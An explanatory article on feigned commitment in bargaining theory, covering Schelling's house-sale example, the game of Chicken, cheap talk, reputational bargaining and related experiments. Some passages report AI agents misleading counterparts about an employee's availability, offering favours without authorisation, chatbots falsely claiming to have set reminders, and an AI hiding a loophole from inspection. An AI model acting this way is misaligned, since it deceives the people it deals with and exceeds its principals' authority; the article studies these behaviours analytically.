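# Feigned commitment: agents that falsely claim to have bound themselves

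## What is a commitment, and what does it mean to fake one?

In the theory of bargaining, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices, so that it will act as stated even if it later prefers not to. A shopper who leaves all but $50 at home has made a commitment, while one who merely intends to spend no more than $50 has not. Commitments affect how other people act because, for example, a seller gains nothing by haggling with a shopper who cannot pay more. A feigned commitment is a false claim or show of having made a commitment, meant to get the same response. The agent may be a person, a company, a state or an AI system. The listener is the party that receives the claim and must decide whether to give way.

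### Why tying one's own hands can pay

The modern study of the subject begins with *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) by Thomas Schelling, then an economist at Yale. The article's central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". It became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding work of game theory, rather than the book itself.

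His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both would rather take any price in between than lose the sale, and both know it, so neither can make a "final offer" stick. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000, so he would rather walk away. The seller sees this and takes the $16,000. Whatever binds someone in this way is called a commitment device. Here it is the bet, which works only if the forfeit is large enough. With a forfeit of only $3,000, the buyer would still gain by paying anything up to $17,000, and the seller could hold out for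 nearly that much.

The device also has to be visible and hard to undo. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. A seller who does learn of it can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling concluded that most contracts of this sort only move the negotiation to a third party, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach.

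It is easier to prove something true than something false, so Schelling advises a buyer who wants the seller to believe in a $16,000 limit to "make it true". An agent that feigns commitment claims to be bound without making the claim true. Schelling (1980) acknowledged this possibility in the later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, writing that a threat must involve some notion of commitment, "real or fake", if it is to amount to anything.

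### Commitments, threats, promises and intentions

Schelling distinguishes ordinary commitments, threats, warnings and promises, which everyday speech does not clearly separate. An ordinary commitment fixes a course of action. A threat fixes a reaction: the speaker will do something harmful if the other party does not comply, though he would rather not do it when the time comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, Schelling prefers the word "warning", because the householder would want to do that anyway. A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other party controls and can enforce or release as it likes.

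As the game theorist Roger Myerson explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), a threat or promise may be valuable to the speaker only because it influences what the other party does. Once the other party has acted, the speaker has no general reason to carry it out. A commitment device provides a reason, whether the speaker's aims are good or bad. For example, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a ransomware attacker whose scheme works better if he can bind himself to restore the data once the victim pays.

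Intentions are harder to distinguish from commitments. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou describes commitment as treating certain options as "off the table". For example, her commitment to teaching a class this morning means putting aside the possibility of some weight training. That is a good use of the word, but it includes cases where only the agent's own resolve rules the option out. For bargaining, the useful sense is the narrower one, in which something would stop the agent, or make it regret backing out, if its resolve failed.

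The line between real and feigned commitment is not sharp. Schelling imagined a buyer who tells a seller he is firmly resolved to pay no more than sixteen, when both know he would pay twenty. Schelling thought that if the seller gives in, neither "bluffing" nor "fooling" adequately describes what happened. A declaration can also be binding by itself, if the buyer states his limit so loudly in front of people whose respect he needs that paying more would humiliate him. A bluff made in public can therefore become a real commitment, perhaps to the bluffer's surprise.

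Calling a commitment "credible" does not always mean that it is real. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its lead in AI, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the committing party will uphold, so a successful fake counts as credible. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between future AI systems, instead defines an agent's ability to commit as its ability to give others a picture of its future behaviour that matches its own. A faker lacks that ability, however convincing it is. Whether an agent has bound itself is therefore a separate question from whether the listener believes it has, and a feigned commitment succeeds when the listener believes the agent is bound and it is not.

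### The game of Chicken

A standard game illustrates the gap with numbers. Two drivers, Ann and Ben, head straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Ann goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The exact figures are arbitrary, as long as losing face is bad and crashing is far worse. Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither driver could gain by changing course alone: Ann goes straight and Ben swerves, or the reverse. Nothing in the table favours either outcome.

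Now Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Ben can see. Jason Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment* that this changes the game. Ann can no longer swerve, so the top row disappears. Ben gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, so he swerves and Ann gets +1. Ben loses because he still has all his options. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the same example to suggest that when AI assistants bargain for people, those that commit more credibly may be more likely to get their way, possibly at everyone else's expense.

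Suppose instead that the wheel was a spare and Ann still has her own. Ben sees what he saw before, draws the same conclusion and swerves, so Ann again gets +1. The two cases differ only if Ben keeps going. Ann then crashes and gets −10 if she has no wheel, but swerves at the last moment and gets −1 if she has one. For any given chance that Ben swerves, faking the commitment therefore does at least as well for Ann as making it, and leaves her nine points better off whenever he keeps going.

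In the first case Ann is a bound agent, meaning she can no longer back down. In the second she is a flexible agent, meaning she still can, whatever she says. If Ann is bound, Ben should swerve and take −1. If she is flexible and means to save herself, he should keep going, because she will swerve and leave him +1. Swerving can make sense even if he isn't certain she is bound, because a crash is so much worse for him than losing the contest.

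If Ann only shouts "I can't steer", that is cheap talk, a message that doesn't affect her payoff, doesn't bind anyone and can't be checked by Ben. Throwing a wheel out of the car seems more informative. If only a driver who has really lost her steering could do it, the signals separate, meaning that bound and flexible drivers send different signals and Ben can tell them apart. But if any driver can buy a spare wheel, the signals pool, meaning that both sorts of driver throw one and Ben's beliefs don't change. Pooling is worse for the driver who is really bound, because if a sceptical Ben keeps going, she loses 10 while a flexible driver loses 1. *Conditional Recall* (2025) states the general condition that a commitment is valuable only if the other parties believe the agent will honour it.

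Throwing out a real steering wheel has its own danger. If Ann and Ben both do it before either has seen the other do it, they crash. Schelling described the same accident in bargaining by letter, where each side signs a binding offer while the other's is still in the post. A commitment race, in which each party wants to bind itself before the others do, makes this outcome more likely.

### Four ways to fake it

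An agent that claims to have bound itself is claiming that a binding device exists, that the device controls the choice in question, that the agent has no undisclosed way to undo or bypass it, and that the agent the device binds is the one that will act. In a fake commitment, any of these claims can be false.

Sometimes an agent claims to be bound by a device that doesn't exist. Schelling noticed that some trucks carried a sign reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". The sign protects a driver who can't open the lock, because a robber gains nothing by threatening him. It protects a driver who has the key just as well, as long as the robber believes it. An invented bet over the price of a house is another example of a nonexistent device.

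An agent can also fake a commitment with a real device that does not control the outcome. Ann did throw away a steering wheel, but it was a spare. In *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment with AI agents acting for employees, one agent led colleagues to think that its employee was unavailable at 4 p.m. because of an appointment. The appointment was real, but she could have moved it. A penalty that is too small to bind also fits here, provided the listener doesn't know its size. In Chicken, a fine for swerving binds a driver only if it exceeds 9, because with a smaller fine swerving is still better than a crash.

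In other cases the device works but has a hidden loophole. The house buyer makes his $5,000 bet with a brother-in-law who has privately agreed to tear up the paper. The bet is in writing, the sum is large enough, and a lawyer who read it would find nothing wrong. Schelling pointed out that any loophole weakens a commitment if the other side can see it, which gives anyone with a loophole a good reason to hide it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the subtler possibility that an AI system might secretly alter something relevant in its surroundings, then rebuild itself so that others could read its workings. Inspecting the system would not reveal the loophole, which lies outside it.

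Finally, the agent shown to be bound may not be the one that will act. Suppose a company sends a purchasing officer to the seller with written orders never to pay more than $16,000. The orders are genuine and the officer will obey them, but a director with no such limit will close the deal. A player could do the same with software by showing one program and running another, even under schemes such as program equilibrium, in which programs read one another's code before they play.

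Evidence against one kind of fake often doesn't rule out the others. A seller who asks to see the signed bet learns that a bet exists, but learns nothing about the brother-in-law.

### What does not count as feigning

A false claim to be bound is feigned commitment only if the agent intends it to influence the listener and knows, or at least suspects, that it is false. Several other things look like feigned commitment to an observer.

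A sincere commitment can fail. If the seller finds the third party and buys the bet out, the buyer may end up paying $18,000 after swearing that he could not, even though he was bound when he said so. If someone else arranges the release, the seller may find it hard to tell this buyer from the one with the obliging brother-in-law. Schelling warned that a concession may "mark a prior commitment as a fraud" and make the other side doubt the next one, so even an honest bargainer needs a persuasive excuse for giving ground.

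An agent can also promise something it wrongly thinks it can do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that say "I will remind you tomorrow" although they will not run again until the user writes. They gave several models 293 such requests. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, four small open-weight models either promised the impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9% of replies. The figure was 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model that also did the grading. Telling the small models what they could and could not do cut these failures nearly in half. This suggests that ignorance was a large part of the cause, but the test covers only what an agent's tools allow, so it cannot show what caused the remaining failures.

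It is harder to tell whether a promise made on someone else's behalf is feigned. Tang and colleagues note the standard result that one agent cannot directly commit another, which is why "a colleague will call you back" is empty coming from a chatbot with no way to reach a colleague. In *Trilemma*, 31 of 180 agents offered a counterpart a favour, such as a review or an "I owe you one", without authorisation from the employee who would have to honour it. An agent was feigning if it knew it lacked that authority but mistaken if it assumed it had it, and a count of offers does not distinguish between these cases.

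Not every "I can't" is fake, since the same words can be a lie from one negotiator and true from another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which classifies deceptive moves between AI agents, counts it as deception when an agent pretends to lack an ability or access that it has, if the pretence serves its goal or misleads the other agent. It does not count an agent's statement that it cannot move from a position fixed by its brief, because that statement accurately describes the brief.

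The reverse of a feigned commitment is a real one that nobody knows about. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks. It plans to announce the machine a few days later, but the attack comes first. Ann would make the same mistake if she removed her steering wheel and hid it under the seat, because Ben wouldn't know and would have no reason to swerve.

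## When should a bare claim to be bound be believed?

If Ann only shouts that she has no steering wheel, Ben has only cheap talk to go on. Whether her claim tells him anything depends on who else would want to make it. In their review *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two views held by economists. Some dismissed such messages on the grounds that nobody has a reason to tell the truth, and others assumed that people who can talk will settle on a good outcome.

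### Who else would say the same thing?

Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has one demanding job and one easy job. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, the employer will believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and every applicant wants it whatever their ability, they will all say their ability is high, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim.

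A claim to be bound is like the second case. Ann gains if Ben swerves, whether or not she has a steering wheel. So if every flexible driver is willing to lie, bound and flexible drivers make the same claim, and Ben can't use it to tell them apart.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that talk can still be informative under a milder conflict of interest, as long as it is vague. Suppose that Sally's ability is a number from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and that she would like the employer to think it is ten points higher than it is. Exact figures are useless, because she would inflate them. But suppose the employer takes anything she says to mean either "below 30" or "above 30". His best guess is 15 in the first case and 65 in the second. If Sally's ability is 20, she wants him to think it is 30. A guess of 15 is closer to that than a guess of 65, so she tells the truth.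 The more she wants to exaggerate, the less she can convey, and in this example she can convey nothing once she wants to add 25 points or more.

A vague version of Ann's claim would not be useful. Even if she could easily swerve, she would do best if her opponent believed she couldn't swerve at all, so she would be tempted to make even the largest exaggeration.

A bare admission of weakness is easier to believe than a bare claim to be bound. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online negotiations and argued that some sellers use round asking prices to show that they will take less for a quick sale. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Buyers can believe this signal because a seller determined to hold out would not want to send it.

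### Aumann's argument

Ann could also say "I'm going straight", which is a claim about her plans rather than her steering wheel. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. It is self-committing if the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to do what she said. When two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests.

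Robert Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argued that passing only the second test is not enough. In Farrell and Rabin's version of his example, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the one hunting rabbits gets 8 and the one hunting stag gets nothing. Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis does best to keep her word, because she gets 9 instead of 8. But if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7, so she would make the same statement either way. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

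"I'm going straight" has the same weakness. If Ben believes it, he swerves, and Ann then prefers to go straight, so the statement is self-committing. But even if she plans to swerve, she wants Ben to believe she'll go straight, because she gets 0 when he swerves too and −1 when he doesn't.

Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested this with 160 people in Manchester, who played ten rounds against changing opponents. Some played the stag hunt above, with the choices renamed Red (stag) and Blue (rabbits). Others played a version in which a player who chose Blue had no reason to care what the other did, so Aumann's objection did not apply. In the sessions with messages, both players announced a choice before making it.

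People announced Red about equally often in both versions, but they kept their word 87% of the time in the version where Aumann's objection did not apply and only 45% of the time in the version where it did. In the first version, pairs reached the best outcome in 70% of rounds with messages and 2% without. In the second, they reached it in 18.5% of rounds with messages and 5.5% without. Aumann was right that these statements are much less reliable when his objection applies, but even then messages more than tripled the success rate.

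### How likely does the claim have to be?

Ben can sensibly swerve without being certain that Ann is bound, and the payoffs in Chicken show how likely it has to be. Suppose that if she is flexible, she can wait to see whether he holds firm and still swerve in time. If Ben yields, he gets −1 against either kind of driver, because a flexible Ann will see him swerve and go straight. If he holds firm, he gets −10 if she is bound and +1 if she is not. Writing p for the chance that her claim is true, holding firm is worth on average

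−10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 11p.

Swerving is better for Ben when −1 is greater than 1 − 11p, or when p is greater than 2/11 (about 18%). He should therefore swerve even if he thinks Ann is four times as likely to be lying as to be telling the truth.

For other stakes, let w be the listener's payoff from winning, y the payoff from yielding and c the payoff from a crash. The listener should yield when

p > (w − y) / (w − c).

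The numerator is what the listener gains by calling a bluff instead of yielding, and the denominator is the difference between his payoffs from winning and from crashing. A worse crash increases the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, so a less credible claim is enough to make him yield.

| Ben's payoff in a crash | He should yield if the chance that Ann is bound exceeds |
|---|---|
| −3 | 50% |
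| −10 | 18% |
| −100 | 2% |
| −1,000 | 0.2% |

The threshold is lower still if bluffers sometimes swerve too late. If an unbound Ann has a 5% chance of doing so, Ben risks a crash even when she is lying, and in the original game he should yield once p exceeds about 14%.

The formula doesn't give p, which depends on how many drivers are really bound and how many of the others would lie about it. Suppose one driver in ten is bound and every bound driver says so. If every flexible driver makes the same claim, p stays at 10% and Ben should hold firm. If only half of them do, then out of 100 drivers he hears the claim from 10 who are bound and 45 who are not, so p is 10/55, which is exactly the threshold of 2/11. If fewer than half would lie, he should yield.

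So a claim raises p only because some flexible drivers won't make it. If all of them would, Ben would learn nothing from the claim and should decide on the share of bound drivers alone. If one driver in five is bound, he should swerve, and a flexible Ann benefits because other drivers really have removed their steering wheels.

If Ben yields to everyone who claims to be bound, every flexible driver without scruples has a reason to claim it, so p tends to fall towards the share of drivers who really are bound. A listener who yields at 2% because the crash would be terrible is especially easy to exploit, since almost anyone can seem that plausible. The calculation also covers only one meeting. If the drivers meet repeatedly, a flexible one may have more to gain from seeming stubborn, and Ben may have more to gain from finding out whether the other is really bound.

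### What people do when they hear a threat

Most experiments on this question use threats or announced plans, which differ a little from a claim to have lost one's freedom to choose. The listener faces much the same problem in both cases, because the speaker would often prefer not to follow through.

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so her threat to reject a low offer ought to be empty. *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) gave each side only partial information about the other's position and let deceptions come to light, so that the victim could punish them. Both lies and threats changed what people offered and accepted, immediately and in the longer run. The literature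 review in *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) reports that responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher ones and were more likely to reject the low offers they did get. The threats therefore carried some information, although nothing forced responders to carry them out.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000), anonymous pairs exchanged messages and offers over four games. Responders who learned that a proposer had deceived them were more likely to reject that proposer's later offers.

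*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) shows more clearly how far threats exceed intentions. In the experiment, 294 participants played 20 rounds with changing partners. In one version of the game, the first player can share, taking $7 and leaving $13, or grab. If he grabs, the second player can accept $3 and leave him $17, or punish him so that both get nothing. In half of the sessions, the second player could write to the first before the key decision. Sharing rose from 40.8% without messages to 58.2% with them, and more than half of the messages contained a threat. In the basic form of the game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message.

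When a first player grabbed despite a threat, the second player carried it out 43% of the time. After other messages, second players punished only 18% of the time. By the formula above, a first player who cares only about money should share in the $7 version if the chance of punishment exceeds 10/17, or 59%. Across the experiment's five versions, this threshold ranges from 53% to 67%. On these averages, people gave way more readily than the odds justified. However, first players may have chosen to defy the threats that looked weakest, in which case the 43% figure would understate how likely the other threats were to be carried out.

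The experimenters also asked everyone what they expected and planned, which avoids this problem. In the basic game, messages raised first players' estimate of the chance of punishment from 41% to 60%, but raised second players' own stated likelihood of punishing only from 38% to 45%.

Other experiments had similar results, with some exceptions. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) describes a game where a defender tries to keep rivals out. Costless threats deterred rivals in early rounds, and defenders became more eager to fight after making them. But in Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment with both promises and threats, people tended to keep their promises and not carry out their threats. Only five of the threats were tested, and one was carried out.

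### Announcements in Chicken

Bare announcements did much worse in an experiment on Chicken itself. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had groups of 20 students play ten rounds against changing partners. If both players swerved, each got 70 points. If only one went straight, that player got 80 and the other got 50. If both went straight, each got 40. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning a dollar. The instructions used neutral labels, with no mention of cars. From the second round on, the computer picked one player in each pair to announce a choice, and then both players chose at the same time.

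Players announced "straight" 148 times and went straight in 43% of those cases. Their partners swerved 30% of the time after hearing "straight", compared with 62% after hearing "swerve". The difference was not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what a player hoping to win by sounding firm would want.

The listeners had good reason not to swerve. In this game a player should swerve only if the other is more than 50% likely to go straight, and the announcers were less likely than that to do so. Given what the announcers did, going straight earned an average of 62.7 points and swerving 61.4. A crash also left a player just ten points worse off than swerving, so the experiment can't show what people would do if a crash were disastrous.

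Overall, only 54% of announcements in Chicken were truthful, compared with 89% in a stag hunt designed so that messages passed both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. In Chicken, a player's action in the previous round predicted her next choice better than her announcement did, matching it 67% of the time. In a later experiment, reported in *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed listeners both words and past actions, and in one treatment past lies as well. Outcomes improved when all of these pointed to the same choice and got worse when they conflicted.

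### Why talk moves people more than theory predicts

One reason to believe a bare claim is that many people dislike lying. In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best to announce cooperation and then defect, yet about half of those who announced cooperation did cooperate. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal (2014), in *Lying about the price?*, studied bargaining in which the proposer could misstate his own offer, and their results fit a model in which some people dislike both lying and being lied to. In the example with 100 drivers, this reluctance to lie raises p above the share of drivers who are really bound. The effect would disappear if the drivers were software agents with no such reluctance.

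Listeners are also more trusting than they should be. Farrell and Rabin observe that people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also say that people lie less, and question one another less, than game theory suggests they should. Trust is reasonable up to a point if many speakers are honest, but listeners in *Credible Threats* expected punishment 60% of the time from people who put their own likelihood of punishing at 45%.

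Threats can also be partly self-fulfilling. Dufwenberg and his co-authors explain this by anger, which they model as a reaction to disappointed expectations. If the second player expects $13 and her partner then grabs, she can get at most $3, so her frustration is 10. In their model, she values an outcome at her own payoff minus the product of her partner's payoff, her frustration and a number for how prone she is to anger. Accepting gives her $3 but leaves her partner with $17, so she prefers to punish if her proneness to anger is greater than 3/(10 × 17), about 0.018. If she had expected him to grab all along, she would feel no frustration and take the $3.

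On this account, a threat works by raising the threatener's own expectations. Once she believes it has persuaded her partner, defiance shocks her, and she may carry out a threat she had meant only as a bluff. A flexible agent can therefore become somewhat bound by its own bluff. The higher rate of punishment after threats is consistent with this, although people who already meant to punish may also have been more likely to threaten.

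Finally, even rivals in Chicken share an interest in avoiding the crash, so an announcement can help them choose between the two stable outcomes whether or not the listener trusts the speaker. Duffy and Feltovich found that exactly one player swerved in 53% of rounds with messages and in 47.5% without. The gain was small, but larger than the overall rate of swerving would produce by chance. In theory, talk could do much more. Blume (2025) shows in *Correlation through Language Games* that conversation can achieve every "correlated equilibrium" of Chicken when players have certain limits on what they can say and understand, and on what they know of each other's limits. A correlated equilibrium is an arrangement that a trusted go-between could set up by privately advising each driver, with neither gaining by ignoring the advice.

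This shared interest helps Ann most if she is the only one talking. If she and Ben both shout "I can't steer", each has given the other the same reason to yield, and they still have to work out which of them will swerve.

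## How much can a flexible bargainer gain by imitating a stubborn one?

When Ann shouts that she can't steer, Ben has one piece of evidence and must act on it at once. In a strike or a house sale, a bargainer can keep up a bluff for months, and each day she refuses to move gives the other side a little more reason to think she never will. Abreu and Gul built the standard model of this in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). In their model, a few bargainers are stubborn: they always demand the same share and never accept less. The others are flexible but can copy the stubborn ones for as long as they like. A stubborn bargainer is a bound agent, and the model is the same whether she is bound by a contract or just by a fixed idea of what is fair.

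### When only one side might be stubborn

Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide $100 and get nothing until they agree. There is a 1% chance that Ann is stubborn and insists on $60, while everyone knows that Ben is flexible. If they were both known to be flexible and equally patient, they would split the money about evenly. But Roger Myerson showed in his 1991 textbook that if offers can go back and forth quickly, a flexible Ann can get almost $60.

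Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain why. Ben will turn down $40 only if he expects Ann to give way soon. If she doesn't, he has to think it more likely that she is stubborn, and eventually he will be sure and take the $40. A flexible Ann can work this out, so she has good reason to hold out until then. Ben knows this, so when offers are frequent he gives in almost immediately.

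Once offers are frequent enough, a 0.1% chance that Ann is stubborn helps her as much as a 1% chance. If the rare stubborn bargainers demanded $90, a flexible Ann could get close to $90 by copying them. She can't gain more than this by imitation, and she can gain this much only if Ben has no reputation for stubbornness himself.

### When both sides might be stubborn

Now suppose that Ben might be stubborn too, and that he also demands $60. Each of them can keep insisting or accept the $40 that the other's demand leaves. Either could propose a compromise, but only a flexible bargainer would do so. By Myerson's argument, a bargainer who reveals her flexibility to an opponent who may be stubborn will soon have to accept his terms, so offering a compromise is little better than giving in.

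Suppose each month of delay costs Ann and Ben about 10% of the value of any deal. If Ann gives in now, she gets $40, so waiting costs her about $4 a month. She waits because Ben might give in first, which would bring her $60, or $20 more. Her expected gain from waiting equals its cost if Ben gives in at a rate of 0.2 a month (roughly an 18% chance in any one month), because 0.2 × $20 = $4. At a higher rate she would certainly wait, and at a lower rate she would give in at once. Neither is stable, so Ben's rate has to be 0.2, which leaves her indifferent between waiting and giving in.

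In general, let a₁ and a₂ be the shares that Ann and Ben demand, which add up to more than 1, and let r₁ be Ann's impatience. Ben's concession rate is then

r₁(1 − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1).

The numerator is what Ann loses by waiting, and the denominator is what she gains if Ben gives in. In the example, the ratio is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2. Ben's rate depends on Ann's impatience and not his own, because it has to keep her indifferent. Her rate is also 0.2, since their positions are the same.

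Only flexible bargainers give in, so the longer someone holds out, the more likely they are to be stubborn. If Ann starts with a 5% chance of being stubborn, Ben should put that chance at 14% after five months, 37% after ten and 100% after fifteen. If Ben's own chance of being stubborn starts at 1%, it would reach only 20% after fifteen months.

That can't be an equilibrium, because a flexible Ben would give in as soon as he was sure that Ann was stubborn. A flexible Ann who had held out that long would wait for him to do so instead of continuing to give in at her steady rate. Both reputations therefore have to reach 100% at the same moment, so Ben's has to catch up with Ann's at the start. Imagine 100 Bens, of whom one is stubborn. If 80 of them give in at once, the 20 who remain include the stubborn one, and Ben's reputation rises to 5%, the same as Ann's. So Ben gives in immediately with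 a probability of 80%, and a flexible Ann can expect 0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $40 = $56.

The table shows how the result changes with Ann's reputation if both demand $60 and Ben has a 1% chance of being stubborn.

| Chance that Ann is stubborn | Chance that Ben gives in at once | Flexible Ann expects | Flexible Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $40 | $60 |
| 1% | 0% | $40 | $40 |
| 2% | 50% | $50 | $40 |
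| 5% | 80% | $56 | $40 |
| 20% | 95% | $59 | $40 |

If everyone knows that Ann is flexible, she gives in at once and gets $40. Raising her reputation for stubbornness to 1% gains her nothing and costs Ben $20, because they now hold out against each other. One of them gives in after about two and a half months on average, by which time the $100 is worth only about $80 to them. Both would have done better to split the money evenly on the first day, but a bargainer who alone admits to being flexible still gets only $40.

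Ann's gain therefore depends mainly on whether her reputation is better than Ben's. The first small advantage is worth the most. Raising her reputation from 1% to 2% earns her an extra $10, while raising it from 5% to 20% earns her only $3 more.

### Why it can pay to imitate a moderate

So far Ann and Ben have each demanded $60. Suppose that Ben holds out for $70 instead, and that each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. Ann would now get only $30 by giving in, so she loses less by waiting and will keep waiting even if a flexible Ben gives in more slowly. But if a flexible Ben gives in more slowly, holding out is weaker evidence that Ben is stubborn. His reputation for stubbornness therefore grows more slowly than Ann's, and he has to make up for it by giving in at once with a probability of 68%. If each has only a one in 10,000 chance of being stubborn, the probability rises to 90%.

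Abreu and Gul consider stubborn people with many different demands and flexible bargainers who can choose which to copy. They show that as stubborn people become very rare on both sides, at similar rates, the delay disappears and each side's share depends only on how patient it is. Equally patient bargainers get half each. If a delayed deal loses value twice as fast for Ben as for Ann, she gets two-thirds. A standard bargaining model with no stubborn people gives the same shares. So when both sides can bluff and any demand might be sincere, a flexible bargainer gains almost nothing from imitation, although she would do worse if she stopped.

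These results assume that each side correctly predicts how the other will behave. Wolitzky (2012), as summarised by Fanning and Wolitzky, dropped that assumption and asked how much a bargainer can guarantee herself against a flexible opponent who is rational but may hold mistaken beliefs about her. She can secure a quarter of the money if there is a 5% chance that she is bound to her announced demands, and about 18% if the chance is 1%. To do so, she has to announce a demand that rises over time to make up for the delay.

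### When holding out does not help

Imitation fails if the other side can get more elsewhere than the stubborn bargainer's terms would leave them. Suppose that Ann and Ben are dividing $100, and each could get $45 elsewhere. If Ann convinces Ben that she will never take less than $60, he will leave rather than accept $40, and she will get $45 instead of the $50 she could have had by admitting that she was flexible. Compte and Jehiel (2002) showed that in such cases nobody tries to look stubborn, and the two sides agree at once. Outside options deter imitation less if Ann can copy someone who demands only slightly more than half, because Ben may then prefer her terms to leaving.

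Imitating a stubborn bargainer also fails if the other side expects the pose to end. The model assumes that stubborn people stay stubborn forever. Fanning and Wolitzky describe an objection Wolitzky raised in 2011, that some people may insist for a long time and then accept anything. If they are more common than people who never give in, the opponent does better to wait, and a long refusal to move no longer puts much pressure on them to concede.

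President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969 somewhat resembles this. He wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam for concessions, and he thought it would help if his opponents believed he might do something reckless. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reconstructed the episode in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003). Over about two and a half weeks, American nuclear forces secretly raised their readiness in ways Nixon hoped Soviet intelligence would notice. Towards the end, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols near Alaska. The public didn't know about the alert, and most of the officers involved didn't know its purpose.

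There is no good evidence that the alert led Moscow to put pressure on Hanoi, and what Soviet leaders made of it is still unclear. Nixon had also given North Vietnam until 1 November to make progress in the peace talks, and he let that date pass without the major attack he had threatened. His staff had drawn up plans for one, so he may not have been bluffing from the start. But the Soviet Union would lose little by waiting a few weeks, and by then the alert was over. The alert involved real nuclear weapons and risked an accident, even if Nixon lacked the resolve to attack.

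### Do people imitate stubborn opponents?

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model by placing stubborn computer players among human ones. Both players first named the share they wanted. After that, either could give in at any moment, but neither could change their demand. Participants knew they might be facing a computer that would never give in, but couldn't tell whether they were. In a control version, they always faced another person.

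People imitated the computers, making the computers' demand more often when they could pass for a computer than in the control version. Some instead opened with a demand low enough to satisfy a stubborn opponent. This second behavior also has some theoretical support. Abreu and Sethi (2003) found that people who insist on, say, 70% can persist in a population only if it also includes people who settle for 30%.

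The model predicts the general pattern of behavior better than the exact numbers. Embrey and colleagues found that participants made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the model predicts, and Fanning and Wolitzky add that many still asked for an equal split. One possible explanation is that some participants were stubborn too, and refused on principle to take less than half. Flexible participants could then imitate them as well as the stubborn computer players the experimenters had included.

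Other experiments also point to fairness. In one by Fanning and Kloosterman, one person made all the offers and could keep making them indefinitely. The pairs agreed on a nearly equal split almost at once, whereas the proposer usually does better when only a single offer is allowed. Myerson's argument predicts roughly this result if the person receiving the offers might be stubborn about getting half.

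Who imitates, and how much, also seems to depend on the setting. Malik, Mihm and colleagues, in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, also planted stubborn players and found that men copied them more than women did, but only when participants didn't know each other's gender. Pairs of men took longer to agree than other pairs. When Heggedal and colleagues let participants walk away, participants imitated the stubborn computers less, as Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts. Bargaining didn't become more efficient, though, because people walked away too often.

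### Commitments that can fail

In Abreu and Gul's model, bargainers are either stubborn or flexible from the start and know which they are. In another group of models, bargainers can try to bind themselves but aren't sure that it will work. Topi Miettinen reviews these models in a chapter of *Bargaining* (2022), a handbook edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman.

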